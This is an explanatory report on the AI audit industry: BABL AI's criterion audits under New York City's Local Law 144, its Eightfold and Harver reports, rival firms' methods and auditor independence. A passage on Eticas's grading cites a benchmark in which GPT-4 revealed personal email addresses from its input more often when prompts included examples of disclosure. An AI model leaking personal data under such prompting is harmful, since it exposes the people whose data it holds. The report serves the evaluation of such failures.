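# BABL AI's place in the AI assurance and third-party audit industry

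## How BABL AI audits an AI system

BABL AI is a small US company in Iowa City that audits artificial intelligence (AI) systems for paying clients. Shea Brown founded it in 2018 and is its chief executive. He trained as an astrophysicist and has taught at the University of Iowa. Gutu writes in *Algorithmic Auditing... it's Not Rocket Science, it's Astrophysics* that Brown turned to auditing after seeing countless examples of bias in AI. BABL AI's *About Us* page lists 23 people, including ten advisers or consultants and four with the title AI Auditor. In its *BABL AI* profile, the data broker ZoomInfo estimates the company's revenue at below $5 million. The firm sells audits, consulting on responsible AI, and online courses, including a certification programme for aspiring AI auditors.

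A third-party audit is an evaluation of a system by an outside body that did not build it and does not sell or use it, done for the benefit of others as well as the client. The audit gives those others assurance, which is an independent practitioner's formal conclusion about how far they can rely on a claim. In a financial audit, for example, investors cannot go through a company's ledgers themselves, so an accountant does it and signs an opinion they can read. Job applicants ranked by an algorithm are in a similar position because they cannot inspect the algorithm themselves.

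Plenty of useful work on AI systems falls outside this definition. In an internal audit, a company examines its own system, or pays a contractor to do so without firm safeguards against conflicts of interest. The work may be excellent, but outsiders have to take the company's word for it. A risk assessment produces only a ranked list of possible harms. *A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems* (Lam, Davidovic et al., 2024) distinguishes this from an external audit, which has to reach an outcome, such as pass or fail, that other people can act on. The paper's six authors all worked for BABL AI, and it is the fullest account of the firm's method.

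### The New York law behind the audits

BABL AI's best-documented audits are those done under New York City's *Local Law 144 of 2021*, which covers automated employment decision tools. These tools are software that scores, classifies or recommends people and substantially assists or replaces human judgement in hiring or promotion. An employer or employment agency may not use one in the city unless the tool has had a bias audit within the past year. The law defines a bias audit as "an impartial evaluation by an independent auditor", which must at least test the tool for disparate impact, a difference in outcomes between racial groups or between the sexes. The city began enforcing the law on 5 July 2023.

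The employer is responsible for the audit. Vendors are not required to commission one, but many do because their customers need it. According to NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023), the enforcing agency's guidance, several employers may share an audit that pools their data, but an employer can rely on it only if that employer contributed its own data or is using the tool for the first time. The employer must then publish on its website, or link to, a summary that gives the date of the audit, the source of the data, the number of people whose race or sex is unknown, and the results for each group. It must also publish the date it began using the tool.

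The arithmetic comes from the NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule for Local Law 144* (2023). For a tool that sorts people into yes and no, the auditor starts from the selection rate, the share of a group that the tool moves forward. For a tool that gives scores, the equivalent is the scoring rate, the share of a group that scores above the median of the whole sample. The impact ratio compares groups:

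impact ratio of a group = that group's rate ÷ the rate of the most favoured group

Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply, and the tool advances 50 men and 40 women. The selection rates are 0.5 and 0.4, so the women's impact ratio is 0.4 ÷ 0.5, or 0.8. That is exactly the threshold of the four-fifths rule, a US rule of thumb that treats an impact ratio below 0.8 as a sign of adverse impact. A tool can still break discrimination law with a ratio above 0.8, or comply with a ratio below it.

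Local Law 144 also does not require a tool to achieve a minimum score. An employer whose tool has an impact ratio of 0.3 can comply as fully as one whose tool reaches 0.99, as long as the audit is recent, the summary is public and candidates have received notice. The law does not require any action on the results, though other laws against discrimination still apply. The NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection keeps no list of approved auditors. Anyone may conduct the audit unless they work for the employer or the vendor, helped to develop, distribute or use the tool, or have a financial interest in either company.

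For *Auditing the Audits* (2025), Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues spent hundreds of hours looking for published audits because they knew of no public register maintained by the city. By early November 2024 they had found 44 reports covering 116 audits by 11 firms. Holistic AI and DCI Consulting Group had each produced 20% of the reports (about nine each), and BABL AI had produced 16% (about seven). The researchers found audits for only about 2% of the Fortune 500, but employers have wide latitude to decide that their software falls outside the law, so nobody can say how many audits ought to exist.

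Weak enforcement of New York City's Local Law 144 probably kept the number of audits small. DCI Consulting's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* describes the New York State Comptroller's review of the city's enforcement from July 2023 to June 2025. The Comptroller found it "ineffective", as quoted in DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). Enforcement may be getting stricter. WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026), a law firm's alert from November, describes an agency with a more aggressive commissioner, more staff and a larger budget, and advises companies to inventory their automated hiring tools.

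### The criterion audit

Lam and colleagues start from the problem that lawmakers who demand audits have mostly not explained how to do one. Two auditors can both sell a "bias audit" but do quite different work, and many publish neither their procedures nor their findings, often because the client's contract forbids it. People then distrust the auditor instead of the audited company, so the auditor also needs to be audited.

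BABL AI models its audits on financial audits. A financial auditor compares a company's own statements with written standards, gathers enough evidence to support an opinion, and signs it. The auditor does not judge whether the company is well run or deserves investment. Because the question is narrow, different auditors can answer it in the same way, and readers know what the signature covers. *Conducting third-party audits for automated employment decision tools*, a BABL AI case study on the UK government's website, also gives practical reasons for this approach. It has a long record in finance and cybersecurity, reduces the auditor's liability, and takes less time and money than having auditors carry out the bias tests and risk assessments themselves.

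BABL AI conducts what it calls a criterion audit, in which an independent external auditor evaluates an AI system to determine whether it meets the requirements of a "normative framework" such as a law or a standard. The audit criteria are written, checkable conditions, and the system must satisfy all of them to count as compliant. Each criterion has to be precise enough for an auditor to reach an unambiguous opinion on the available evidence. Lam and colleagues consider an auditor independent if the auditor has no contract with the company, or if the company pays the auditor under rigorous safeguards against conflicts of interest. The second arrangement is the norm in financial auditing.

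The definition comes with four requirements. The criteria must be standardised and open to the public. The audit must aim to measure compliance with a particular framework or give assurance against it. Auditors must have standardised training and accreditation. The results must be public, at least in a restricted form that protects the company's security and trade secrets without hiding the outcome.

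BABL AI meets some of these more easily than others. It includes its criteria in its public reports, although Brown (2026), in *How Do You Actually Conduct a Bias Audit?*, calls the current set "proprietary". Accreditation is harder because the profession is young. Lam and colleagues concede that auditors learn largely on the job. Brown describes an internal programme through which the firm certifies its own people. Its lead auditors also hold a certificate from ForHumanity, a non-profit that writes audit criteria.

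An audit runs through five steps:

1. The auditor scopes the system, learning through questionnaires or interviews what it does and how the company governs it.
2. The client submits documents as evidence for each criterion. The auditor reviews them, asks for more where they fall short, and forms a first opinion.
3. The auditor verifies the evidence, for example by examining communication logs or watching the client's staff repeat a calculation.
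4. The auditor publishes a report with the result for each criterion, the overall outcome and a formal opinion. The client may see it beforehand to point out factual errors or material omissions.
5. The system receives a certificate of the outcome.

In practice, before the first stage of the audit, BABL AI's staff ask a prospective client a series of questions to find out whether it has tested its tool enough to qualify, and give guidance if it has not. The audit can formally end in "Pass", "Minor Remediations" or "Fail", but this screening alone would make failures rare, because a company that would fail on the first day gets help before it is audited.

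The criteria for Local Law 144 fall into three groups. The disparate impact criteria cover the definition of the tool, the data, the choice of metric and the calculation of the ratios. The governance criteria require the client to have a person or committee responsible for bias risks, with defined duties and real influence over product changes, and evidence that they carried out those duties before the audit began. The risk assessment criteria require the client to show that it has identified and evaluated the ways its tool could produce bias.

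The law requires only the disparate impact analysis. Lam and colleagues include the rest because they doubt that anyone can trust the numbers without it. In their example, a hiring tool displays candidates in pages, and recruiters mostly contact the people on page one. An analysis of the scores alone might look fine but miss the point at which the tool affects people's chances. A decent risk assessment would identify the page layout as an issue, and the auditor could then ask whether the client's metric accounts for it. The firm deserves credit for doing a stronger audit than the city demands, but the audit still covers only what the client knows, measures and writes down.

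### The Eightfold audit of May 2023

Eightfold AI sells recruitment software. Its Matching Model compares a candidate's skills and experience with a job's requirements and gives a score from 0 to 5, in half-point steps. BABL AI applied its method to this very large system in an audit with Brown as lead auditor, reported in *Summary of Bias Audit Results* (2023).

Another company, TruEra, tested the model in early March 2023, using applications to US jobs from 2021 and 2022 across Eightfold's customers. BABL AI's auditors did not test the model themselves. They inspected the documents, interviewed Eightfold employees, observed some of the analytical procedures, looked at samples of the test data and questioned the people in charge of governance. They followed parts of ISAE 3000, an international assurance standard, and aimed at "reasonable assurance", a high level of confidence but not a guarantee.

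The results by race and ethnicity were as follows:

| Group | Impact ratio | Scoring rate | Applications (rounded) |
|---|---|---|---|
| White | 0.881 | 0.611 | 3.66 million |
| Hispanic or Latino | 0.893 | 0.619 | 1.03 million |
| Native American or Alaskan Native | 0.896 | 0.621 | 48,000 |
| Two or more races | 0.933 | 0.646 | 449,000 |
| Native Hawaiian or Pacific Islander | 0.972 | 0.674 | 27,000 |
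| Asian | 0.997 | 0.691 | 3.72 million |
| Black or African American | 1.000 | 0.693 | 1.65 million |

Black applicants had the highest scoring rate, 0.693, which was the baseline for the other groups. White applicants had the lowest, 0.611, for a ratio of 0.881 (0.882 from the rounded rates). Men and women had nearly the same rate, with a ratio of 0.987 for women. The lowest ratio in the report was 0.830, for White women compared with Black women, so no ratio fell below 0.8.

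Every group in the table has a scoring rate above 0.6, even though no more than half of a sample can score above its own median. Scores move in half-point steps, so many applications will tie at the median, and the calculation may have counted ties as above it. Or the median may come from a wider pool that includes applications without a declared race. The report contains no explanation, and the impact ratios could change depending on the reason.

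The calculations excluded applications with unknown demographics, and the summary doesn't include a count of them. The tables list about 16.2 million applications with a declared gender but only 10.6 million with a declared race, so at least 5.6 million lacked information on race.

Eightfold passed on disparate impact, governance, risk assessment and overall. A pass is a verdict on the testing and the management around it, and only indirectly on the tool. BABL AI's opinion is that Eightfold's bias testing and results complied with the criteria "in all material respects". The firm states that it did not certify the model as "bias-free", that the audit did not ensure sufficient testing for groups other than race and gender, and that it took no view on whether the model counts as an automated employment decision tool. A ratio below 0.8 would not have meant automatic failure, since the criteria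 call for a justification of the disadvantage in that case.

Clients do not always pass on BABL AI's caveats. In July 2025 BABL AI audited Harver's Soft Skills Platform, a set of games that measure candidates' behavioural traits. Harver had run the bias tests itself. The impact ratios by race were all 0.914 or higher, and BABL AI passed the platform in every section. This time the report did state how many applicants were of unknown race (317,513, two thirds of the total). It also repeated that BABL AI was not certifying the model as "bias-free". Yet the explanatory sheet that precedes the report, pymetrics' *Understanding Your Assessment*, tells employers that the audit's findings show the tools to be "fair and unbiased".

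### Who should run the tests

Both audits were attestation engagements, in which the client tests its own system or has another firm test it, and the auditor verifies the reported results. In a direct engagement, the auditor does the testing. (Lam and colleagues call these "indirect verification" and "direct assessment".) BABL AI offers both, and its people have given different accounts of which is better.

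The 2024 paper bases its procedures on attestation, in which one party tests the system and another judges the testing. This is partly for efficiency. A company may run hundreds of algorithms, and if an internal team has already tested them, an outside auditor can check that work faster than repeat it. The paper also cites independence, since auditors who run the tests themselves may lack the "critical distance" to judge whether they ran them well. It acknowledges, however, that direct assessment may protect better against rubber-stamping.

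In April 2026, Brown called the direct engagement "the more thorough path". He said it gives stronger evidence of due diligence, and that organisations generally need it when their audience is a regulator, a corporate buyer's procurement team or a legal department.

The two statements are compatible, because the paper addresses who can judge a test impartially and Brown addresses how much the auditor finds out. But they support different choices for a client and different judgments of how much a published audit is worth.

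Attestation is cheaper and leaves sensitive data largely where it is. BABL AI promises clients on its *AI Audits* page that they need not install software or connect a platform, and gives an average of two to three weeks once the documents are in. Brown's more recent figure, for most engagements of either type, is five to eight weeks from start to final report. However, attestation depends on the client. BABL AI acknowledges in the UK case study that companies "can still lie, hide problems, or modify testing results" in ways that its auditors cannot detect.

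Problems can come from choices that look technical as well as from outright lying. Someone has to choose the metric, the data and the threshold before a ratio can be calculated. Harver's figures, for instance, hold for the default setting, where a candidate above the 50th percentile is recommended, but employers can change the scoring bands. In a direct engagement, the auditor makes such choices. In an attestation engagement, the client makes and defends them, and the auditor decides whether the defence is reasonable.

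The NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's 2023 guidance prohibits the use of inferred demographic data in Local Law 144 audits, but BABL AI's criteria in the Harver report allow it if the client justifies the method. Brown also mentions inferring demographics from other signals, with documentation and legal advice, as one option for vendors that lack this information. Neither the Eightfold report nor the Harver report mentions any use of inferred data.

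Under the same guidance, the independent auditor's evaluation must include calculations of the rates and impact ratios. In its attestation work, BABL AI assumes that verifying someone else's calculations is enough. That is a plausible reading, but a strict regulator could read the guidance as requiring the auditor to do the calculations.

Direct engagements take more skilled time and require access to the model or its data, which involves privacy agreements. They can also reduce critical distance, because an auditor who chose a poor metric is badly placed to notice the mistake. Still, a direct engagement is more useful to a reader outside the company. A second auditor can restore the distance by reviewing the first one's tests, though this adds expense. But if a client altered a result before submitting it, reviewers who see only documents, interviews and samples may miss the change, however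 many of them there are.

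## How ORCAA, Holistic AI, Eticas and ForHumanity differ from BABL AI

BABL AI checks a client's evidence against written conditions. Not every auditor thinks this is the best way to find out whether a system harms people, and some audit without a client. ORCAA, the consultancy of the mathematician Cathy O'Neil, starts by considering whom an algorithm could hurt. Holistic AI sells testing software. Eticas, Gemma Galdon-Clavell's firm, has audited systems without their owners' cooperation. ForHumanity, Ryan Carrier's non-profit, writes audit criteria and certifies the people who apply them. All five organizations were active in 2026.

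The table compares the five organisations. A blank cell means there is no documented answer.

| | Who pays | Access for the auditor | Who writes the criteria | What becomes public | What else it sells |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BABL AI | The employer or vendor under audit | Documents, staff and data samples; in a direct engagement, the model or its data | BABL AI, from a law or standard | A report with the criteria, results and opinion | Consulting, courses |
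| ORCAA | Companies and public agencies | Live or test data from the client, or data that a regulator collects | ORCAA, case by case; in its insurance work, the regulator | The regulator's insurance study | Governance advice, monitoring design, training |
| Holistic AI | The company that makes or uses the tool | Data that the client uploads | New York City, for its own law; otherwise Holistic AI | The New York summary, which the employer posts | Governance software |
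| Eticas | Clients, for commissioned audits | The running system; for outside audits, interviews and public data | Eticas | Outside audits; risk definitions, but few grading thresholds | |
| ForHumanity | | None, because other firms do the auditing | Its volunteer contributors | Criteria and guidance | Certification exams |

### Starting from who could be harmed

ORCAA, short for O'Neil Risk Consulting & Algorithmic Auditing, holds that "there cannot be a universal algorithmic auditing checklist", because the harm an algorithm does depends on who uses it and for what. In a statement on US Senator Chuck Schumer's website, O'Neil writes that an audit at her company starts with the question "For whom could this fail?" Its auditors answer this with an Ethical Matrix, a grid that shows who has a stake in the system and what could go wrong for them. For a hiring tool, the grid might include applicants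 with disabilities, whom the tool could screen out even if the race and sex ratios in a Local Law 144 audit looked fine.

ORCAA's staff write in *Auditing Algorithmic Risk*, published in MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East, that an audit of this kind only raises alerts, and experts must then try to solve the problems. Under Lam and colleagues' definitions, much of this is risk assessment, because it gives outsiders no pass or fail result to act on. An ORCAA auditor could fairly reply that a pass result also has little value if the auditor asked the wrong questions.

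ORCAA calls its measurement procedure Explainable Fairness. The auditor chooses a protected group and an outcome, such as getting an interview, and measures the difference between groups. If a legitimate factor, such as a relevant credential, might explain the difference, the auditor accounts for it and measures again. Any large difference that remains is a problem. A New York bias audit stops after the first measurement. ORCAA's extra step makes the result more informative, but someone has to decide which factors are legitimate.

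A regulator made that decision in ORCAA's best-documented public work. Washington, DC's Department of Insurance, Securities and Banking hired ORCAA to study car insurance premiums, and the American Academy of Actuaries credits ORCAA with the analysis. The department's report, *Evaluating Unintentional Bias in Private Passenger Automobile Insurance*, covers 2019 to 2021. The department required every insurer selling private car policies in the city to hand over data. The analysts looked at policies with one driver and one vehicle, which make up 64% of the total, and inferred each driver's race from names and addresses with a statistical method.

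Under the department's test, premiums are racially equitable if *the difference* between groups is *small enough* after accounting for *allowed factors*. Each of those three terms had to be defined. The analysts measured the difference by linear regression but set no threshold for "small enough". They allowed a factor if an ordinary person could see why it would affect losses, or if nobody expected it to correlate strongly with race.

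White drivers paid $705 a year on average and Black drivers $1,031, a gap of $326. Accounting for age, driving record, claims history and other factors reduced the gap by only about a sixth, to $271. But Black drivers' average losses were 2.38 times those of white drivers, while their premiums were only 1.46 times those of white drivers. According to Carrier Management (2024), an insurance trade publication, the industry quickly claimed the study as confirmation that its pricing was not unfairly discriminatory. The department pointed instead to credit scores and home-ownership discounts, which may correlate with race. It had collected no data on either, so the study could not settle the argument.

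Still, no insurer could decline this audit. The department also asked the insurers what they did about bias, and none gave any sign of having checked whether its rating factors correlated with race. An audit that a vendor commissions covers one company that has agreed to it. O'Neil acknowledged this problem in AlgorithmWatch's *Lawmakers should provide rule-based descriptions*, saying that the really destructive algorithms tend to come from "companies who would never hire me to audit them".

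ORCAA also offers to infer race and gender for hiring clients. Its safeguards prevent its staff from seeing identifying information and the client from seeing individual inferences. ORCAA advertises this service for Local Law 144 audits, even though New York City's 2023 guidance rules out inferred data.

### Software between audits

A yearly audit describes a tool as it was when the data was collected, but the vendor may update the model a month later, or a different mix of people may apply. Holistic AI therefore has its clients test continuously. According to Holistic AI's *NYC Local Law 144*, the client uploads its data, and the software cleans it, calculates the impact ratios, flags disparities and drafts the public summary. The software also suggests remedies and prompts the client to check again during the year. Where New York's fixed formula doesn't apply, Holistic AI chooses metrics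 and thresholds to suit the system's outputs and context.

The company gives sound advice on missing data: "Never drop rows silently." BABL AI's summary of the Eightfold audit does not count applications of unknown race, and it would have been better if BABL AI had followed this advice.

In a case study on the UK government's website, Holistic AI presented its platform as a way to conduct independent, impartial audits. But on its current sales page for Local Law 144, it tells customers, "You may still need a third-party auditor to sign off." According to a Holistic AI article, the recruitment marketplace Hired chose the company as its auditor after Hired's chief technology officer vetted several candidates. Holistic AI also tied for first with DCI Consulting in Gerchick and colleagues' count of New York reports.

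This caveat makes Holistic AI less of a rival to BABL AI. A client that runs its tests on Holistic AI's platform produces the kind of evidence that BABL AI verifies in an attestation engagement. TruEra produced such evidence when it tested Eightfold's model. Combining the two services is cheap and lets the client check for bias more than once a year.

It also depends on the software measuring the right thing. In *A new association wants to professionalize the AI auditing industry*, an article from the privacy professionals' association IAPP, Galdon-Clavell recalled clients who had invested in a platform for finding and reducing bias. When Eticas examined it, she said, it was doing something else. She named no vendor, and she sells a competing service, but any auditor who reads a platform's results without testing the platform runs the same risk.

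### Auditing without permission

Eticas audits companies that haven't hired it, which is a way to reach the companies that would never hire O'Neil. Galdon-Clavell founded the firm in 2012. According to Eticas Foundation's *Investigating AI Where It Actually Lives*, the firm added a non-profit venture that works with affected communities in 2023, and expanded to the United States.

In an adversarial audit, the auditor examines a system from outside, without its owner's help. Eticas' *Adversarial Algorithmic Auditing Guide* (2023) lists seven methods, including scraping a service's public output, posing as users through "sock puppet" accounts, gathering data from volunteers, and comparing a system's results with public records.

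Eticas sometimes sought cooperation before starting an adversarial audit. Spanish authorities use a system called VioGén to estimate the risk that a woman will suffer further violence from a partner or former partner, and it holds more than 3 million registered cases. According to Eticas' *Auditing the use of AI to assess risk. The case of Viogén*, the firm from 2018 on repeatedly offered the ministry a free and confidential internal audit. The ministry received the idea well but did not act on it. In 2021 Eticas began an external audit with the Ana Bella Foundation instead, and it published the report in March 2022.

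Eticas then audited RisCanvi, which estimates the risk that prisoners in Catalonia will reoffend and has influenced parole decisions there since 2009. For *Automating (In)Justice*, the auditors interviewed inmates and people working in and around the prison system, and compared RisCanvi's risk factors with public data on prisoners and reoffending. They concluded that the tool was neither reliable nor fair enough. They found arbitrary correlations between risk factors, professionals who did not fully understand the tool, and inmates who were unaware of their own classification.

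BABL AI's usual procedure would probably have missed the last of these, because its evidence comes from the client and inmates do not write the client's documents. But auditors working from outside can see a pattern without being able to establish its cause. For example, Eticas reports that staff change RisCanvi's results in fewer than 5% of cases, and treats this as a sign that humans hardly intervene. It could also mean that staff usually agree with the score. Case files might settle the question, but Eticas worked from interviews and public data.

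A company that never agreed to an audit can also ignore it. When Computer Weekly asked TikTok, Uber and Bolt about Eticas's audits, none replied.

For systems it can test directly, Eticas gives grades from A to E instead of a pass or fail. *The Eticas AI Risk Taxonomy* (Galdon Clavell, Accuosto and Gohar, 2026) illustrates this with published benchmark results on leaks of personal data by an early version of OpenAI's GPT-4. The model revealed an email address from its input in 0% of trials when the prompt contained no example of such a disclosure, 51% with one example and 84% with three. Eticas converts each rate into a severity score from 0 to 5, here 1, 4 and 5. The worst score sets the grade, which here is an E.

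The average leak rate across the three tests is 45%, but this average obscures the more important pattern, which is that the safeguard holds until someone applies light pressure. Galdon Clavell and colleagues say that clients and regulators ask "what is the worst thing you found and how bad is it". A grade answers that question better than BABL AI's three outcomes do. But Eticas publishes its risk definitions without most of its severity thresholds, so a reader can learn what the firm looked for but generally not how bad a result must be to earn a D. BABL AI does print its criteria in the report.

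An auditor that runs its own tests may still choose the wrong ones. In December 2025 Eticas audited Career Scoops, a careers chatbot for schoolchildren, and found no significant differences in the tone of its answers by gender, age or location. Eticas' *AI Audit Leaflet* (2026), a working draft of a public summary modelled on nutrition labels, acknowledges that the audit never compared the careers that the chatbot recommended to each group. The audit could therefore have missed a chatbot that was equally warm to everyone but steered girls towards nursing and boys towards engineering.

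### ForHumanity writes the rules

ForHumanity takes the opposite view to ORCAA on checklists. According to ForHumanity's *Independent Audit of AI Systems*, a system either complies with a criterion or does not, and no auditor may certify an organisation as partly compliant. The auditor is liable for the final report. ForHumanity argues that vague criteria push auditors to avoid risk by presuming that a system fails. That may be true of an auditor who fears a lawsuit, but one who wants to keep a paying client has a reason to interpret vague criteria in the client's favour, which makes the case for precise criteria stronger than ForHumanity suggests.

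ForHumanity drafts its criteria in the open. It had more than 3,200 contributors by July 2026, according to its *Guidance on Supporting AAA System Procurement v1.0* (2026). (AAA stands for AI, algorithmic and autonomous.) *CORE AAA System Governance* explains that a general governance scheme called CORE is the prerequisite for all the others, which each cover a particular use and jurisdiction. One of these covers automated hiring tools under EU law, and *AEDT Certification Use Case Definitions* (2026) is part of the January draft of its second version. Tailoring the criteria in this way partly meets ORCAA's objection about context, but a harm that no contributor thought of would still go unchecked.

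ForHumanity leaves audits to others. It told NIST, the US standards agency, that it trains and certifies individual auditors and licenses qualified firms to carry out audits or prepare clients for them. It has offered courses for free and charged for the certification exams. In ForHumanity's *Infrastructure of Trust for AI*, auditors contract with the organisation they audit but act on behalf of the public.

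ForHumanity is therefore more a supplier to BABL AI than a competitor. BABL AI's lead auditors hold ForHumanity's certificate. Brown is a ForHumanity fellow, according to his profile at GRC World Forums, and he wrote a paper on reducing bias in datasets with Carrier and two others. Both organisations model their work on the financial audit and prefer conditions that an auditor can check. ForHumanity's conditions come from a large group with no stake in any one audit, whereas BABL AI wrote the set it uses for New York and earns fees from applying it.

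### An association for the auditors

Brown, O'Neil and Galdon-Clavell are all founding members of the International Association of Algorithmic Auditors (IAAA), though they may disagree about method. *BABL AI’s CEO, Dr. Shea Brown, helps Establish International Association* (Werner, 2023) dates its founding to a conference in Barcelona in November 2022, but IAPP reported it as new in late 2023. The association set out to provide training and, eventually, certification standards, and hoped to investigate members who broke those standards. An investigation would be a mild sanction in New York, because auditors there don't need a membership or licence.

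In June 2025, when BABL AI had been in business for seven years, the IAAA held a closed-door conference in Seville with Stanford University and the European Centre for Algorithmic Transparency. In a statement published in A-LIGN's *The Seville Declaration on the Professionalisation of AI Auditing* (2025), the participants said they had found no consistent terminology, little agreement on the qualifications an auditor needs and no consensus on methods or metrics. They promised to begin with a "minimum viable audit" for different uses.

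Patrick Sullivan, who leads the group that wrote the association's body of knowledge for auditors, comes from outside the circle of small firms. He is a vice-president at A-LIGN, a compliance and certification company. Established professions are also setting up their own credentials. *Six additional global credentials now included among prerequisites*, from the IT auditors' association ISACA, describes the association's advanced certificate in AI audit. Candidates must already hold a recognised credential, such as that of a certified public accountant or information systems auditor, so an astrophysicist who learned to audit algorithms on the job would have to qualify in one of the older professions first.

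### Accountants and certifiers

The small firms also have larger competitors. DCI Consulting specialises in hiring, so it competes directly with BABL AI for New York bias audits. Among the Big Four accounting firms (Deloitte, EY, KPMG and PwC), KPMG offers AI model validation and services for ISO/IEC 42001, the international standard for how an organisation manages AI, according to its Swiss firm's brochure *ISO/IEC 42001 certification* (2026). Deloitte and KPMG have both been in the market for some time, and the German Marshall Fund's *AI Audit-Washing and Accountability* cited their marketing as a sign that an AI audit industry was developing rapidly.

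Certification bodies mostly examine the organisation. BSI, the UK's national standards body, certifies companies, including KPMG Australia, to ISO/IEC 42001. It has also published a standard for certifiers, to guard against what it calls a "wild west" of unchecked providers. An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate shows that a company has a working process for managing its AI, but not whether a particular hiring tool favours men, which is the sort of question BABL AI, ORCAA and DCI Consulting investigate.

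Some large certifiers assess individual systems. In March 2026, the testing company DEKRA announced that it was the first organisation authorised to assess biometric AI systems under the EU's AI Act (Biometric Update, *DEKRA to conduct conformity assessment on high risk biometric systems*).

The large firms can therefore offer recognised credentials, a presence in many countries and, in some cases, official authority. Certifiers also face stricter limits on selling advice. NABCB's *Checklist for Document Review Report for AIMS 42006* (2026), from India's accreditation board, bars certifiers from giving company-specific consultancy or carrying out a client's internal audits. A small firm that earns part of its income from consulting would lose revenue under that rule.

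The small firms focus on a particular system and the people it affects, and their methods are public, so outsiders can criticise them. KPMG also does technical testing, through its model validation work. A certifier needs an applicant, and the Spanish ministry never applied to have VioGén certified. The system got an outside audit because Eticas was willing to do one without being asked.

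## Can an auditor paid by its client be independent?

In June 2022, a year before New York City began enforcing Local Law 144, BABL AI asked the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection what it meant by an independent auditor. Brown (2022) wrote that the law required independence without making clear what it involved, which would confuse companies and make audit results uncertain. He asked whether a company's internal audit team could do the work. He also asked whether one firm could sell both advice and bias audits to the same client, or whether the city should restrict such side income, as the Sarbanes–Oxley Act of 2002 does for US financial auditors. BABL AI had a stake in the answer because it sold both services.

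### What the city decided

The city's final rule, as Lam and colleagues summarise it, excludes anyone with a contractual interest in the company, so an employee cannot audit the employer. The audit contract itself can't count as such an interest, or nobody could charge for an audit. Some employers apparently missed the exclusion. For *Auditing Work*, Groves, Metcalf and colleagues (2024) interviewed 16 people who worked with the law between July and December 2023, and heard that some companies had audited themselves because they considered another department independent enough.

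Brown's other question got no clear answer, because the rule does not list the services that an auditor may not sell to the client. A consultant who redesigned a tool's scoring presumably helped to develop the tool and would be disqualified from auditing it. It is much less obvious whether the rule excludes a consultant who advised the client on collecting demographic data, or on setting up the kind of committee that BABL AI's governance criteria call for.

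Financial auditors have less room for interpretation. Sarbanes–Oxley bars the auditor of a public company from selling that company certain other services, such as bookkeeping or the design of its financial information systems. The ban applies client by client, so an accounting firm can run a large consulting business as long as it doesn't sell the forbidden services to companies it audits. Under *ET Section 100* of the PCAOB, the board that oversees the auditors of US public companies, a direct or material indirect financial interest in a client also impairs independence. New York's rule has a similar test for financial interests but no equivalent ban on other services.

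Appearances matter in finance too. In a statement on the views of accounting staff at the US Securities and Exchange Commission, Munter (2022) warns of conflicts of interest "in fact or appearance". He gives the example of an accounting firm with financial ties to a private equity group. The staff think that firm would find it hard to audit any company in the group and still comply with the general standard of independence.

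The largest UK accounting firms and their regulator have gone further by separating the firms' audit practices operationally from the rest of the business, without new legislation. According to CPIA's *OpSep Mythbuster* (2026), the government dropped its planned audit reform bill in January 2026. A company with about two dozen people can't easily separate its audit practice this way, but it can refuse to audit anyone it has advised.

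### What BABL AI declares

BABL AI has declared its independence in nearly the same words since at least 2023. In its audit of Eightfold's Matching Model that year, it states that its role "conforms to ForHumanity and Sarbanes-Oxley definitions of Independence" and that the payment of fees has no bearing on its decision. The declaration also appears in its *Bias Audit for New York City Local Law 144* (2024), an audit of the recruitment company Gem, and in its June 2026 report on Eightfold's AI Interviewer.

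The fees are also fixed, according to Eightfold AI's *Our bias audit results, published in full* (2026). This rules out the most direct conflict of interest, a bonus for passing, but BABL AI still has an interest in winning next year's contract. It audited the Matching Model in 2023, 2024 and 2026. The reference to Sarbanes–Oxley is also voluntary, since the act governs audits of public companies' accounts, and no regulator checks whether an AI auditor meets its standards.

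BABL AI makes its clearest statement about consulting in the UK government case study, where it says that all its auditors have carried out risk and bias assessments "for other clients". The word "other" suggests that BABL AI advises some companies and audits different ones, which Sarbanes–Oxley allows. But BABL AI also guides prospective audit clients who are not ready for an audit. Explaining what a criterion means is harmless, but showing a client how to write the risk assessment that BABL AI will then judge is advice. BABL AI does not explain the limits of its guidance.

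The declaration also doesn't list any services that BABL AI refuses to sell to audit clients, and it doesn't disclose whether the client has bought consulting or courses from BABL AI. Each report could include this information in one sentence. Courses are probably less of a concern than consulting, because they mainly teach a client's staff what auditors look for, and BABL AI already publishes its criteria.

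BABL AI's own argument for attestation supports a strict separation between auditing and advising, because an auditor who advised the client on how to run the tests lacks critical distance in much the same way as one who ran them.

### Opinion shopping

Lam and colleagues, who earn their living in this market, argue that the incentives would be a concern even if every auditor were honest, because the client chooses and pays the auditor. Little or nothing stops an auditor from making its audits easy to pass in order to win customers, and a client can look for the auditor most likely to give a favourable opinion, a practice known in finance as opinion shopping. An auditor with stricter independence rules than its competitors therefore risks losing business. It is more profitable to meet only the legal minimum, even if that minimum is too weak to protect the quality of the audit. Strong independence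 rules in finance have two hundred years of precedent and the backing of regulators, but AI auditing has nothing comparable.

A company can comply with Local Law 144 however bad its ratios are, so it does not need a lenient auditor to comply. But it may want a certificate to show its customers. If it fears a "Fail" from BABL AI, it can hire an auditor that calculates the ratios without giving a verdict. BABL AI's verdicts make its reports more useful, but they also give nervous clients a reason to go elsewhere.

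An auditor can also be lenient in choosing the data. One auditor told Groves and colleagues that an auditor acting in bad faith could "very easily pick rows that would give stellar results".

There is little direct evidence of opinion shopping in New York. Gerchick and colleagues found 13 reports from 2023 that were followed by another in 2024, and almost all had the same auditor in both years. The one visible switch was by Covey, a recruitment software vendor, which moved from Conductor AI to Idiro Analytics. Clients may not shop around, or they may have done so before the first audit and been satisfied with the result. Researchers can't tell which, because nobody publishes which auditors each client approached and turned down.

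### The case for staying close to the client

Some auditors think that strict separation makes audits worse. One told Groves and colleagues about needing to work closely with clients on how they managed their data "in order for me to be able to do a better audit". Clients often had poor data or were reluctant to share it. One client had no records of gender and assumed an even split because the US population is about half male and half female. Others were "frugal" with their data at first and gave full access only after early results pointed to a problem. An auditor who only reviews the paperwork may not get usable data from clients like these.

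The interviewees did not agree on what an auditor is. Groves and colleagues sorted them into four roles, some of which overlapped:

- preparing a company for an audit, for instance by improving its data collection
- conducting the audit and writing the report
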